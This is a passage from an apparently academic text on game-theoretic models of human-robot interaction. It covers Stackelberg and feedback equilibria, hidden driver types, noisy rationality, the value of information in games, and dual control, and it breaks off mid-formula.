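*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) analyses Stackelberg games in which the same players meet repeatedly and the follower has to estimate the leader's policy from the leader's past actions. A fixed action is easy to learn, but the probabilities of a mixed policy take many observations to estimate. Until the follower has learned them, it may not respond as the leader planned, so the leader can do better with an easily learned policy than with one that would be better if the follower already knew it.

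The leader can also be wrong about the follower. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) study a leader that starts with one model of the follower's replies, receives a better one during the game and plans again. They prove that a leader starting with the wrong model can end up with a lower total cost than one that knew the right model throughout. This was not rare in their simulations of collision avoidance. It is possible because the leader revises its first plan after the follower has begun to act on it.

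*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) showed in the laboratory that how a machine adapts can determine which equilibrium people reach. Participants moved a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on the participant's action and a hidden action by the machine. The machine's own cost was neither aligned with the participant's nor opposed to it. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

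In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action step by step to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, which was better for them. A machine that responds almost at once is in effect a follower, and a person who tries different actions discovers which one leads to the response that is best for them.

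In the second experiment, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and then chose its best rule given that estimate. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted further in the person's favour. In the third, the machine varied how strongly its action depended on the person's, measured the effect on its own cost and kept changing the rule in the direction that lowered that cost. The outcome moved to the point the machine would have picked if it had controlled both actions, even though the participants were still responding as well as they could to its rule.

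### Plans and reactions

The choice of equilibrium also depends on what the players commit to. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, taking the other's sequence as given. In a feedback equilibrium, each chooses a policy that responds to the state at every step.

The earlier handle example shows the difference if the person and the robot each push twice. The handle again starts 12 cm from the target, and each player minimizes the squared final error plus the squares of its own two pushes.

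In the open-loop equilibrium, every push equals the final error e, so e = 12 − 4e, and all four pushes are 2.4 cm. The calculation for the feedback equilibrium starts from the last step. With a distance x remaining, each player pushes x/3, which leaves an error of x/3 and costs each player 2x²/9. Each player takes that future cost into account when choosing its first push of about 1.85 cm. The second push and the final error are both about 2.77 cm.

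| Solution | First push (cm) | Second push (cm) | Final error (cm) | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team optimum | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 16.0 |
| Open-loop Nash | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 17.3 |
| Feedback Nash | 1.85 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 18.7 |

In the feedback equilibrium, both players hold back at first because each knows the other will make up part of any shortfall. Open-loop players lack this incentive because they treat the other's second push as fixed.

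The feedback solution does worse here, but it can respond to disturbances. If something knocks the handle after the first push, feedback players adjust, while open-loop players make the second push they had planned. Liu notes that feedback equilibria are also subgame perfect, meaning the policies remain an equilibrium from every state the game might reach, even unexpected ones. This rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. For example, a driver's threat to enter the crossing even after the robot has irrevocably gone first can support a Nash equilibrium, but an ordinary driver would not carry it out.

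Liu nevertheless computes open-loop solutions because feedback solutions are much harder to find. A common compromise is to replan at every step, as Krusniak and colleagues' drones did. Peters calls this model-predictive game play. Replanning lets the robot react to surprises, but each open-loop plan still leaves out how the robot's current action will change the other player's later actions.

### Treating the person as a follower

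Many driving planners treat the robot as the leader. They calculate the person's best reply to each trajectory the robot might follow, then choose the trajectory with the best result for the robot. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that this makes the person a "pure follower", who knows the robot's plan in advance and never tries to change it. A planner with this model can overestimate its influence on the person and drive too aggressively.

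At the crossing, the robot's payoff from yielding is at least 1, and its expected payoff from going is 4 − 14q, where q is the probability that the person goes anyway. Going is therefore worth the risk only if q is below 3/14, or about 21 per cent. A planner that treats the person as a perfect follower sets q to zero and never makes this comparison.

Fisac and colleagues tested the effect of including this influence in the robot's short-range plan during a simulated motorway merge. The merge succeeded when the plan left the influence out, but when the plan included it, the robot car moved into the other lane before it had passed the human-driven car, and the two collided. In another test, a robot car that planned two seconds ahead encountered a driver who held a constant, slow speed. The planner predicted that she would accelerate out of the way. When she did not, the car braked hard and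 remained stuck behind her.

Their own planner still treats the person as a follower, but in a weaker sense. The person responds, with some noise, to the robot's current action, one half-second step at a time. When the assumed noise was very high, the car stayed behind and did not try to overtake. The evidence counts more against assuming that people can foresee and will accept a robot's plan than against having the robot lead. All the drivers were simulated, and the tests covered a few manoeuvres on a two-lane road.

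In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested people's responses to a robot car that acted as the leader. The car was designed to slow them down, on the assumption that they wanted to make progress without crashing and would make the best reply to its moves. The 45 online participants chose from a menu of manoeuvres, and another 10 drove a simulator with a wheel and pedals. Each participant met the robot car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

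People often yielded at first, but by the end they yielded less and passed the robot more. The change was statistically significant overall, though not for online participants at the roundabout, where few had yielded to begin with. The simulator drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so it is less likely that they were simply learning to drive the simulator. One proposal is to make the robot less predictable, for example by rewarding it for varying its route or for keeping people unsure of its aims. This may preserve its influence, but it also makes the robot harder to understand.

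A person may also start to lead. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) simulates a driver who at first responds to a robot car, then switches to acting first and expecting the car to respond. A car that always planned as leader lost its influence, and collisions increased.

### Adding hidden types

So far, both drivers have known the payoffs. Suppose instead that a share μ of drivers have an emergency and go no matter what the robot does, because for them waiting would be worse than a crash. The others have the payoffs in the first table, and the robot cannot tell the two groups apart.

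A Bayesian Nash equilibrium specifies a policy for every type of player, and each policy must be a best reply, averaged over the types the other player may have. In one equilibrium, the robot yields and all drivers go. In another, the robot goes, ordinary drivers yield and emergency drivers crash into it. Against these drivers, the robot's expected payoff is 4 − 14μ from going and 2 − μ from yielding, so this equilibrium exists only if μ is at most 2/13.

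If the robot can observe something before it chooses, the solution must also specify what the robot believes after each observation. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of policies and beliefs such that every policy is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

In this game, the robot sees how fast the driver approaches. A driver with an emergency always approaches fast. An ordinary driver can also approach fast, at an extra cost c in fuel and risk. The robot then goes or yields, and an ordinary driver does the opposite. As before, the robot should go only if the probability it assigns to an emergency is below 3/14.

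Suppose that 30 per cent of drivers have an emergency. If c is 4, an ordinary driver does worse by imitating them, because speeding to force the robot to yield would bring 4 − 4 = 0, compared with 1 for a slow approach. The robot can then tell the two types of driver apart by their speed. It yields to fast cars and goes ahead of slow ones, for an expected payoff of 3.1. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

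If c is only 1, an ordinary driver gets 3 by speeding up and 1 by slowing down. All drivers now approach fast, which is a pooling equilibrium, and the robot learns nothing from their speed. Its belief stays at 0.3, and it yields every time and gets 1. No slow car ever appears, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the robot should believe if it sees one. We must assume a belief for that case, but the choice is easy here because only an ordinary driver would approach slowly.

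Other cases fall in between. If c is 1 and only 10 per cent of drivers have an emergency, full concealment is not an equilibrium, because the robot would then go ahead of every fast car. In equilibrium, ordinary drivers speed up about 41 per cent of the time, and the robot yields to one fast car in three. How much an action reveals therefore depends on what imitation costs and how the robot will use the information.

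### People who do not play equilibria

One objection is that people do not calculate any of this. The participants studied by Chasnov and colleagues ended up close to several equilibria, but they had one simple action to choose, could see their cost on a bar at every moment, and had time to experiment. A driver at a crossing has one chance and no such display. Game theorists have responded by weakening the requirements for an equilibrium.

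In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player chooses better actions more often but not always, and each correctly anticipates the other's mistakes. The usual version gives both players the Boltzmann rule of the noisily rational person. At the crossing, the symmetric equilibrium satisfies

q = 1 / (1 + exp(β(13q − 2))),

where q is each driver's probability of going and 13q − 2 is the advantage of yielding. With β = 1, q is about 0.24, and the cars collide 5.8 per cent of the time. As β grows, q falls towards 2/13. A robot that meets a driver with q = 0.24 should yield, for an expected 1.76, because going would bring only about 0.6.

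Noise does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. With β = 1, there are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver goes 88 per cent of the time and the other almost never does. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) therefore allows a noisily rational person to be either the leader or the follower.

Models of limited depth drop the requirement that expectations be correct. A level-0 driver goes or yields with equal probability. A level-1 driver makes the best reply to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. Against a level-0 driver, going has an expected payoff of −3 and yielding 1.5, so level-1 drivers yield. Level-2 drivers expect the other car to yield, so they go. A level-1 and a level-2 driver pass smoothly, two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers crash. These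 predictions are definite, but the robot has to know the person's level, and adding one level reverses the person's action.

### Inferring which equilibrium a person is playing

The robot can also try to learn which equilibrium the person has chosen. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, applied this idea to a robot and two simulated pedestrians whose paths cross. They found eight qualitatively different equilibria. In two, all three circle round each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, they pass through one at a time, in a different order in each.

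The robot solves the game from 50 random starting guesses to find a varied set of equilibria. It then watches how the others move, gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted those movements, and plays its own part in the most probable one. In effect, the people choose the equilibrium and the robot follows it. Over 100 simulations, the robot and both pedestrians did better on their own objectives than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. However, the simulated pedestrians followed an equilibrium of the robot's own model, and critics dispute the assumption that people do this.

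In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), Bansal, Xu and colleagues tried a similar method on people. "Parallel play" is a term from child psychology for children who play beside each other without playing together. Two simulated robot arms shared a table, and each had to move its own block to its own destination. Faster plans were better, and a collision counted as taking infinite time. As at the crossing, there were often several equilibria, which differed in which arm went first.

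The robot considered eight plans for each arm, including staying still, and found the equilibria among the 64 combinations. It discarded any equilibrium that was worse for both arms than another. To choose among the rest, it multiplied two probabilities, one based on a social norm that the arm with the shorter clear path goes first and the other based on the person's movements so far, which suggested whether this person tended to go first or give way.

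The researchers compared this "Bayes-Nash" robot with a defensive one and a selfish one. The defensive robot planned for the worst the person might do, while the selfish robot assumed the equilibrium that suited it best. They counted safety stops, in which the system halted the arms to prevent a collision. In 30 trials with simulated people, the defensive robot was the safest and slowest, and the selfish robot was fast but made the most stops. The Bayes-Nash robot was about as fast as the selfish one, with far fewer stops.

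Six people then controlled the other arm with a gamepad, for six trials with each robot. The defensive robot's trials took 36.2 per cent longer than the selfish robot's, and the Bayes-Nash robot was again about as fast as the selfish one. But the Bayes-Nash robot now made the most safety stops, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. The sample was too small for significance tests.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the robots that behaved consistently. Stops became less frequent over the trials with the defensive and selfish robots, but with the Bayes-Nash robot they rose and then levelled off. A robot that always goes first becomes the leader because people learn to wait for it, whereas people can't learn a fixed pattern from a robot that keeps adapting. The drivers in the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues also learned a consistent robot's habits, but they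 used them to get past it. Alternatively, people may have waited because the robot could act faster than they could with a gamepad, so waiting was the easier way to finish.

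## What watching a person's move is worth

The trials of the Bayes-Nash robot suggest that watching people does not always help. The value of information, which measures how much it helps, is a player's expected payoff with an observation minus the expected payoff without it. In a game, both must be equilibrium payoffs, because a person who knows that the robot is watching may move differently.

### A game with two doors

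In an invented example, a person privately wants to leave a room by the left or the right door, each with probability 1/2, and walks towards one of them. A robot sees which one and then picks a door itself. It gets 1 if it picks the door the person wants and 0 otherwise. The person gets w if the robot is right, and loses c > 0 for walking towards the unwanted door. The value of w is positive if the robot is a porter that will hold the door open, and negative if it is a guard that will block it.

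A robot that cannot watch the person's move has to guess. It is right half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/2. The value of watching depends on how w compares with c.

| Person's stake, w | What the person does | How often the robot is right | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −c and c | Walks straight to the wanted door | Always | 1/2 |
| Above c | Depends on the equilibrium | Always or half the time | 1/2 or 0 |
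| Below −c | Reveals nothing by walking | Half the time | 0 |

In the top row, the robot's choice can change the person's payoff by at most the size of w, which is less than the person loses by walking the wrong way. Walking straight is therefore a dominant policy (it is best whatever the robot does), so the robot follows and is always right. This is true even if w is slightly negative. With w = −0.1 and c = 0.2, the person would prefer the robot to be wrong, but a detour would lose them 0.2 and gain them at most 0.1.

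If w is above c, the person is willing to take a detour to make the robot choose correctly. In the best equilibrium for both, the person walks straight to the door they want and the robot picks that door. There is also an inverted equilibrium, in which the robot always picks the door the person did *not* walk towards, so the person has to walk towards the unwanted door to be understood. This gives the person w − c, which is better than the 0 from walking straight and being misread.

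There are also equilibria in which the robot learns nothing from the walk. The robot cannot ignore the walk in these equilibria, because the person would then walk straight to save c, and the walk would be informative again. To keep the person indifferent, the robot has to follow the walk slightly less than half the time, with probability 1/2 − c/(2w). With w = 1 and c = 0.2, the robot follows 40 per cent of the time, and the person expects 0.4 from walking straight and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from walking the other way. If the person walks towards each door half the time whatever the goal, the robot has no reason to change either. It is hard to see how two players who both want the robot to be right would get into this equilibrium, and a small disturbance would end it. If the robot followed a little more often, the person would do better by walking straight, and the robot would then do better by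 always following.

### A person who wants the robot to be wrong

When w is below −c, every equilibrium is uninformative. Suppose the robot picks the left door with probability p after seeing the person walk left, and with probability q after seeing them walk right. Whichever door the person wants, walking towards the other one lowers the robot's chance of picking the wanted door by p − q. The person therefore gains by doing so if |w|(p − q) is greater than c.

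If a disguise pays, the person always walks the wrong way, so the robot should always pick the opposite door. That makes p − q equal to −1, and a disguise no longer pays. If a disguise does not pay, the person always walks straight, so the robot should always follow. That makes p − q equal to 1, and a disguise then pays. The two strategies are therefore consistent only if |w|(p − q) equals c, which makes the person indifferent. Since p − q is then a fraction, the robot must be randomising after at least one of the two walks. It will do that only if that walk leaves its belief at 1/2, which means that people with either goal are equally likely to walk that way. They must then be equally likely to walk the other way too, so neither walk gives the robot any information about the person's goal.

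In the symmetric equilibrium, the person walks towards each door half the time, whatever the goal, and the robot follows with probability 1/2 + c/(2|w|). With w = −1 and c = 0.2, that probability is 0.6. A person who walks straight loses 0.6 on average. One who walks the other way loses 0.4 because the robot is right less often, plus 0.2 for the detour, for the same total of 0.6. Overall, the robot is right half the time, as often as it would be without watching the person.

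The person still loses more on average with a robot that can see (0.6) than with one that cannot (0.5). When unwatched, the person walks straight. The extra 0.1 comes from the detours the person makes half the time when watched, and nobody gains it.

Watching regains its value abruptly when the disguise takes enough effort. With w = −1, raising c from 0.2 to 0.9, perhaps by moving the doors further apart, leaves the value of watching at 0. Once c passes 1, the person walks straight and the value jumps to 1/2.

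Watching also regains its value if the person does not know about it. A person who feels unobserved walks straight, so a hidden robot is always right. If the person instead thinks the robot is watching with probability ρ, a disguise saves at most ρ|w|, and walking straight is better as long as ρ is below c/|w|, which is 0.2 in the example. A robot that secretly watched just under a fifth of all encounters, chosen at random, would therefore be right every time it watched, even if the person knew the probability. The hiders in Ghose and colleagues' experiment left their routes only when the seeker came into view, which suggests a similar advantage for a seeker that keeps its distance.

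A robot that watches openly can also gain by committing itself to follow the walk just under 60 per cent of the time. The person would then lose slightly more than they gained by disguising their walk, so they walk straight and the robot is right almost 60 per cent of the time. Without the commitment, the robot follows about as often in equilibrium, but the walk carries no information. The commitment is worth nearly 0.1 to the robot, provided that the robot keeps it and doesn't start following every time once it sees people walking straight.

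### When more information cannot hurt

In the two-door game, watching sometimes didn't help the robot, but it never made the robot worse off. Free information never harms a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it and do as well as before.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gave a precise meaning to "more information". An experiment here is any observation whose result depends on an unknown state, possibly with some chance involved, such as a camera reading. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using it can achieve any pattern of expected losses that they could achieve with the other. Checking every decision problem directly would be hard, so Blackwell related this condition to a simpler test of whether someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's.

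Suppose one camera identifies the person's door correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. If a robot with the better camera reversed one reading in four at random, it would be right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, the same as with the poorer camera. The better camera is therefore at least as good for every purpose. Blackwell showed that one experiment is more informative than another whenever randomly altering its results can reproduce the other's probabilities of each result. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states. Others extended the converse to experiments with finitely many possible results, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

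In many pairs of experiments, neither passes the test against the other, and the better one then depends on the decision. For example, a person is equally likely to want the left or the right door, and a robot can either unlock the left door or do nothing. Unlocking it gains 1 if the person wants that door and loses 10 if not. One sensor beeps half the time when the person wants the left door and never when they want the right. It is worth 0.25, because it beeps a quarter of the time and the robot can then safely unlock the door. A second sensor beeps 60 per cent of the time when the person wants the right door and never when they want the left. It is worth nothing, because even when it stays silent, the risk that the person wants the right door is too high for the robot to unlock the left. Yet the second sensor provides more mutual information, the standard measure in communication theory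 of the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal.

The law also depends on the decision-maker understanding the sensor. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that Blackwell's result applies to people who maximise expected utility and know how the information is produced. If a robot believes that its camera is right 90 per cent of the time when it is actually right 40 per cent of the time, it will follow the camera and do worse than if it had guessed.

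A team that chooses its policies together can ignore new information, so more information cannot lower the payoff of its best joint plan. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, credit Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya with extending Blackwell's ranking to teams. But more information can leave a team worse off if it does not use its best plan. Suppose that the person and the porter robot both receive 1 if the robot is right, and both lose 0.2 if the person walks the wrong way. If the robot cannot watch, they each get 0.5 on average. If it can watch, the best plan gives them 1 each and the inverted code gives 0.8. The uninformative equilibrium gives them only 0.4, so a team in that equilibrium would do better if the robot could not watch.

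In a zero-sum game, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it. It only adds to the policies the player can choose from, so it cannot lower the payoff the player can guarantee (the security value), which in these games is also the equilibrium payoff. This holds whether or not the opponent knows about the information, because the security value already allows for the most damaging reply.

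The robot guard in the two-door game shows how such information can be valuable without improving the robot's guesses. With w = −1, the game would be zero-sum if the robot received the 0.2 that the person loses by taking a detour. The equilibrium would be the same, with the person walking at random and the robot guessing right half the time. The robot would also receive 0.2 in half of the encounters, so watching would be worth 0.1.

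Pęski found the exact condition for one arrangement of information, A, to be at least as good for a given player as another, B, in every finite zero-sum game. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended the result to continuous measurements, such as positions and speeds. A is at least as good as B if and only if some way of adding noise to the player's own observations in A produces the same arrangement as some way of adding noise to the opponent's in B. When the two players' sensors err independently, this means that the player's sensor must be at least as informative in A as in B, and the opponent's must be no more informative in A than in B.

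*The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* (Gossner and Mertens, 2020) defines when two arrangements are informationally equivalent and shows that only equivalent arrangements have the same value in every zero-sum game. These theorems can show which arrangement is better, but not by how much. In *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that each player always gains from knowing more and that the value of information is concave in the conditional probabilities that describe it. Any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game, so no general theorem could establish much more, and the size of the benefit depends on the game's payoffs.

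### When knowing more makes a player worse off

Outside these cases, free and accurate information can do harm. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* attributes the difference to the other players, who, unlike nature, may change their behaviour because of an experiment.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to join a venture with a trading robot. If the person stays out, both get 0. If the person joins, the robot chooses between sharing a safe return, which gives them 2 each, and betting the funds on whether a price will rise or fall. A rise and a fall are equally likely. If the robot bets correctly, it gets 3 and the person loses 3. If it bets incorrectly, it loses 5 and the person gets 0.

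| What the robot knows | What happens | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the price | Person joins, robot shares | 2 | 2 |
| The price, and the person knows this | Person stays out | 0 | 0 |
| The price, but the person thinks it knows nothing | Person joins, robot bets | 3 | −3 |

An uninformed robot expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from betting, so it shares, and the person is willing to join. An informed robot would get 3 from betting and 2 from sharing, so it would bet. A person who knows the robot has the forecast therefore stays out. The forecast is worth −2 to the robot if the person knows about it and +1 if the person does not.

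To solve the problem, the robot would have to bind itself to share, or show the person that it never received the forecast. It cannot solve the problem by promising to ignore the forecast, because once the person has joined, ignoring it would lower the robot's payoff by 1.

A less accurate forecast may do no harm. If the forecast is right with probability a, betting earns the robot an average of 3a − 5(1 − a) = 8a − 5, which exceeds 2 only when a is above 7/8. If people know the robot has the forecast, it gets 2 at any accuracy up to 87.5 per cent and 0 above that. A designer who improved the forecast from 85 to 90 per cent would lose every customer if customers could see the change.

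The forecast is only about a price, which neither player can influence or conceal, so the harm does not come from spying on the other player. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives another example in which more information hurts every decision-maker, even though it is only about outside chance events.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a simpler game, from Bassan and colleagues, in which both players do worse when they have both seen a card than when neither has. The card is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its colour aloud, then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best by naming the other colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each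 gets $2.

If the players agree not to look, they may not keep to the agreement. The cases in which only one player looks, and the other knows it, show why. The first player's payoff is listed first.

| | Second does not look | Second looks |
|---|---|---|
| **First does not look** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First looks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If neither player has looked, the second player gains by looking, because that player can then match a correct guess and contradict a wrong one. Once the second player has looked, the first does better by looking too, and both end up with $2. The first player would not have looked alone, because an uninformed second player would know that the first had an incentive to name the true colour and would copy it.

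Seeing the other player's move can leave a player worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of two manufacturers who choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second sees the first's output before choosing, and the first knows this, the first produces 6 and the second's best reply is 3. They then earn 18 and 9, so the second earns 7 less than it did when it couldn't see its rival's output. It cannot credibly threaten to produce 4 anyway, because once the first has produced 6, the second earns more by producing 3. A driver who sees a robot car commit to going first loses in the same way.

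Bertschinger and colleagues also show that in nearly every game, including zero-sum games, some small change in what a player observes gives that player more information but a lower payoff. This is consistent with the theorems about zero-sum games, because the theorems apply when a sensor is compared with a noisier version of itself, whereas Bertschinger and colleagues measure information with a single number, such as mutual information, and let a sensor's error rates change in any direction. The two door sensors show how a robot could end up with a lower payoff by exchanging one kind of information for a larger amount of another.

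They also raise a difficulty with putting a figure on the value of any observation. A game may have several equilibria with the observation and several without it, so the value depends on which two the analyst compares. This is why watching was worth either 1/2 or 0 for the porter. They suggest starting from the equilibrium the players are actually in and calculating how their payoffs change as the information improves very slightly.

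In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan and colleagues prove that everyone benefits from more information if, with that information, a single combination of payoffs is best for all the players at once. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The porter's game meets this condition because the robot and the person both get their highest possible payoffs, 1 and w, when the person walks straight and the robot follows. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium, and they may still end up in the uninformative one.

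The condition is necessary only in a limited sense. Bassan and colleagues show that when no single combination is best for everyone, one can construct a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player prefers to have less information. But information may still be useful in a particular game. For example, a guard with w = −0.1 and c = 0.2 gains 1/2 from watching, even though no outcome is best for both sides.

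### Open and secret observation

The trading robot lost because the person knew it was informed. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that such examples do not show that information is harmful, because they compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is informed and one in which everyone knows that the player is not. He places both situations inside one larger game and shows that if only one player receives better information, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

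For the trading robot, the larger game could begin with a chance event that gives it the forecast on one occasion in ten. The person knows these odds but not the result. Joining is still worthwhile, so the robot gets 3 with the forecast and 2 without it, which makes the forecast worth +1 in this game. Hailin Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In the usual models, players may assign a negative value to free information, but relaxing the assumption of common knowledge (that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) can remove this negative value.

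The loss of 2 is still real despite Neyman's argument. A company deciding whether to advertise its robot's new forecasting system is choosing between two games, because customers will know about the system. Neyman's theorem addresses a different question, whether the robot is better off with the forecast once the customer's beliefs are fixed.

Those beliefs may lie anywhere between certainty and complete ignorance. If the person thinks that the robot is informed with probability s, the person's expected payoff from joining is 2(1 − s) − 3s = 2 − 5s, so the person joins as long as s is below 0.4. If the person's estimate is correct, the robot's average payoff is 2 + s, which rises towards 2.4 as s approaches 0.4, while the person's falls towards 0. Above 0.4, the person stays out and both get 0, even if the robot has no forecast and intends to share. Such a robot would gain by proving that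 it has no forecast.

Someone who sees a robot's camera cannot usually tell what the robot infers from the pictures. Models of deliberate surveillance often make the cautious assumption that the watched side knows more. For example, *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the watched side knows both what the watcher's sensors report and how accurate they are.

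The timing of a robot's research on a person can also matter. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) shows that the receiver of a signal can end up worse off in some games by openly learning something beforehand, as a robot might by consulting records before it watches someone walk. These include some games with only three possible states, three actions and two signals. The person may send a less revealing signal to a receiver who already knows more.

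An outsider can use the difference between open and secret information to influence a game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study such an outsider in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*. Their outsider, called a maven, has information that matters to the players and can choose what to tell them. They ask which outcomes the maven can turn into the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. In the trading example, an outsider who knew the price could secretly sell the forecast to the robot for up to 1. The outsider could then threaten to announce that the robot had it, and the robot would pay up to 2 to prevent this.

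The same contrast appears on a larger scale in markets. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who own corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn that depend on which condition occurs, and their utility is the sum of the logarithms of their consumption in the two years.

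Someone who secretly learns that next year will be good can sell their claims to bad-year corn, which will be worthless, at the usual price and buy claims to 133 more units of good-year corn. Counting the matching gain from early news of a bad year, secret knowledge raises the person's expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. It rises to 10.883 if the person puts all their wealth into the right claims, waits for the news to become public and then sells some of them at the higher price. A trader who has finished buying therefore has a strong incentive to publish the news. If everyone hears the news at the outset, prices change at once, nobody gains by trading and each person consumes what they already owned. Expected utility stays at 9.537, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

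This result holds only if people can do nothing with the news except trade. If people can also invest corn now to produce more next year, a public forecast is useful because everyone can invest for the right conditions. The secret is still worth far more to the person who has it. Hirshleifer considers selling the secret even more attractive than speculating on it, although the seller may find it hard to prove that it is genuine.

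## Acting so that a person's goal shows

A person who shares a kitchen or a road with a robot responds to its moves, so the robot can sometimes choose a move that prompts them to reveal their goal. For example, when a car edges towards the next lane, the driver there soon shows by their reaction whether they will make room. Control engineers studied this kind of probing long before anyone applied it to people.

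### Steering and learning at once

Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) began the theory of dual control. A controller that does not fully know the system it controls must steer it towards the objective and also disturb it enough to learn how it responds, so that later steering is better. The same action has to do both, and the action that reveals the most about the system is often not the one that serves the task best. A driver who tests the brakes of a hired van in an empty street loses a few seconds, but then knows when to brake at the next junction.

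Suppose a robot car reaches a crossing, and the driver coming the other way is either attentive or distracted, each with probability 1/2. The robot's payoff is 1 if it yields, 4 if it goes and the driver is attentive, and −10 if it goes and the driver is distracted. Going has an expected payoff of −3, so a robot that must decide immediately will yield.

The robot can also creep forward before it decides. An attentive driver slows down in response with probability 0.9, and a distracted driver with probability 0.1. The robot therefore sees the other car slow half the time, and its belief that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.9. Going now has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6. If the other car does not slow, the belief falls to 0.1 and the robot yields, for a payoff of 1. The average payoff is 1.8, so creeping forward gains 0.8 over yielding immediately, minus any losses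 from delay and risk.

The 0.8 arises because the robot acts differently after the two reactions. A planner that works backwards from the last decision finds it automatically, even though these payoffs include no separate reward for learning.

Probing is possible only if the robot's actions change how much it learns, and in some systems they do not. Control theorists say an action has a dual effect when it changes both the state and the remaining uncertainty about the state. Corva (2026) gives a small example in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. A robot's position after its next move has a variance of 2 around the point it aims for, and a sensor then measures the position with an error variance of 1. The reading cuts the variance from 2 to 0.67 wherever the robot goes, so the robot learns the same amount from every move.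 If the sensor's error variance is instead 1 + x², where x is the distance from the origin, the reading cuts the variance to 0.67 at the origin but only to 1.43 at x = 2.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse proved that when a linear system with quadratic costs has no dual effect, the best controller can treat its estimate as if it were correct. They also argued the converse, but Corva reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in that part of the proof and a counterexample.

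The distinction matters for the handle that a person and a robot push together. Suppose the person's push equals the distance to the target times a gain K, which describes how strongly the person responds, and the robot can measure the push to within 1 cm. In this simple model, if the robot knows the target but not K, shoving the handle farther from the target helps it estimate K. The estimate is accurate to within 0.5 when the handle is 2 cm from the target, and to within 0.1 when it is 10 cm away. If the robot knows K but not the target, shoving does not help, because the robot can estimate the target equally well wherever the handle is.

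Kitchens and roads offer more scope for learning about goals, because the robot's actions can change which choice the person faces next.

Calculating the best mix of steering and learning is rarely practical. *Adaptive dual control* describes the optimal solution as computationally intractable. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, attribute part of the difficulty to nested averages. To compare two plans, the robot must average over the responses it might see, update its belief after each one, and then do the same for the responses that might follow. This is easy for two steps at a crossing, but just five possible responses at each of ten steps produce nearly ten million sequences.

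### A price for information

Most practical planners therefore reward information directly. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief,

H(b) = −Σ_g b(g) · log₂ b(g),

where the sum runs over the person's possible goals. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain. It is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely, and log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, when 30 recipes are. The expected information gain of an action a_R is the expected fall in entropy:

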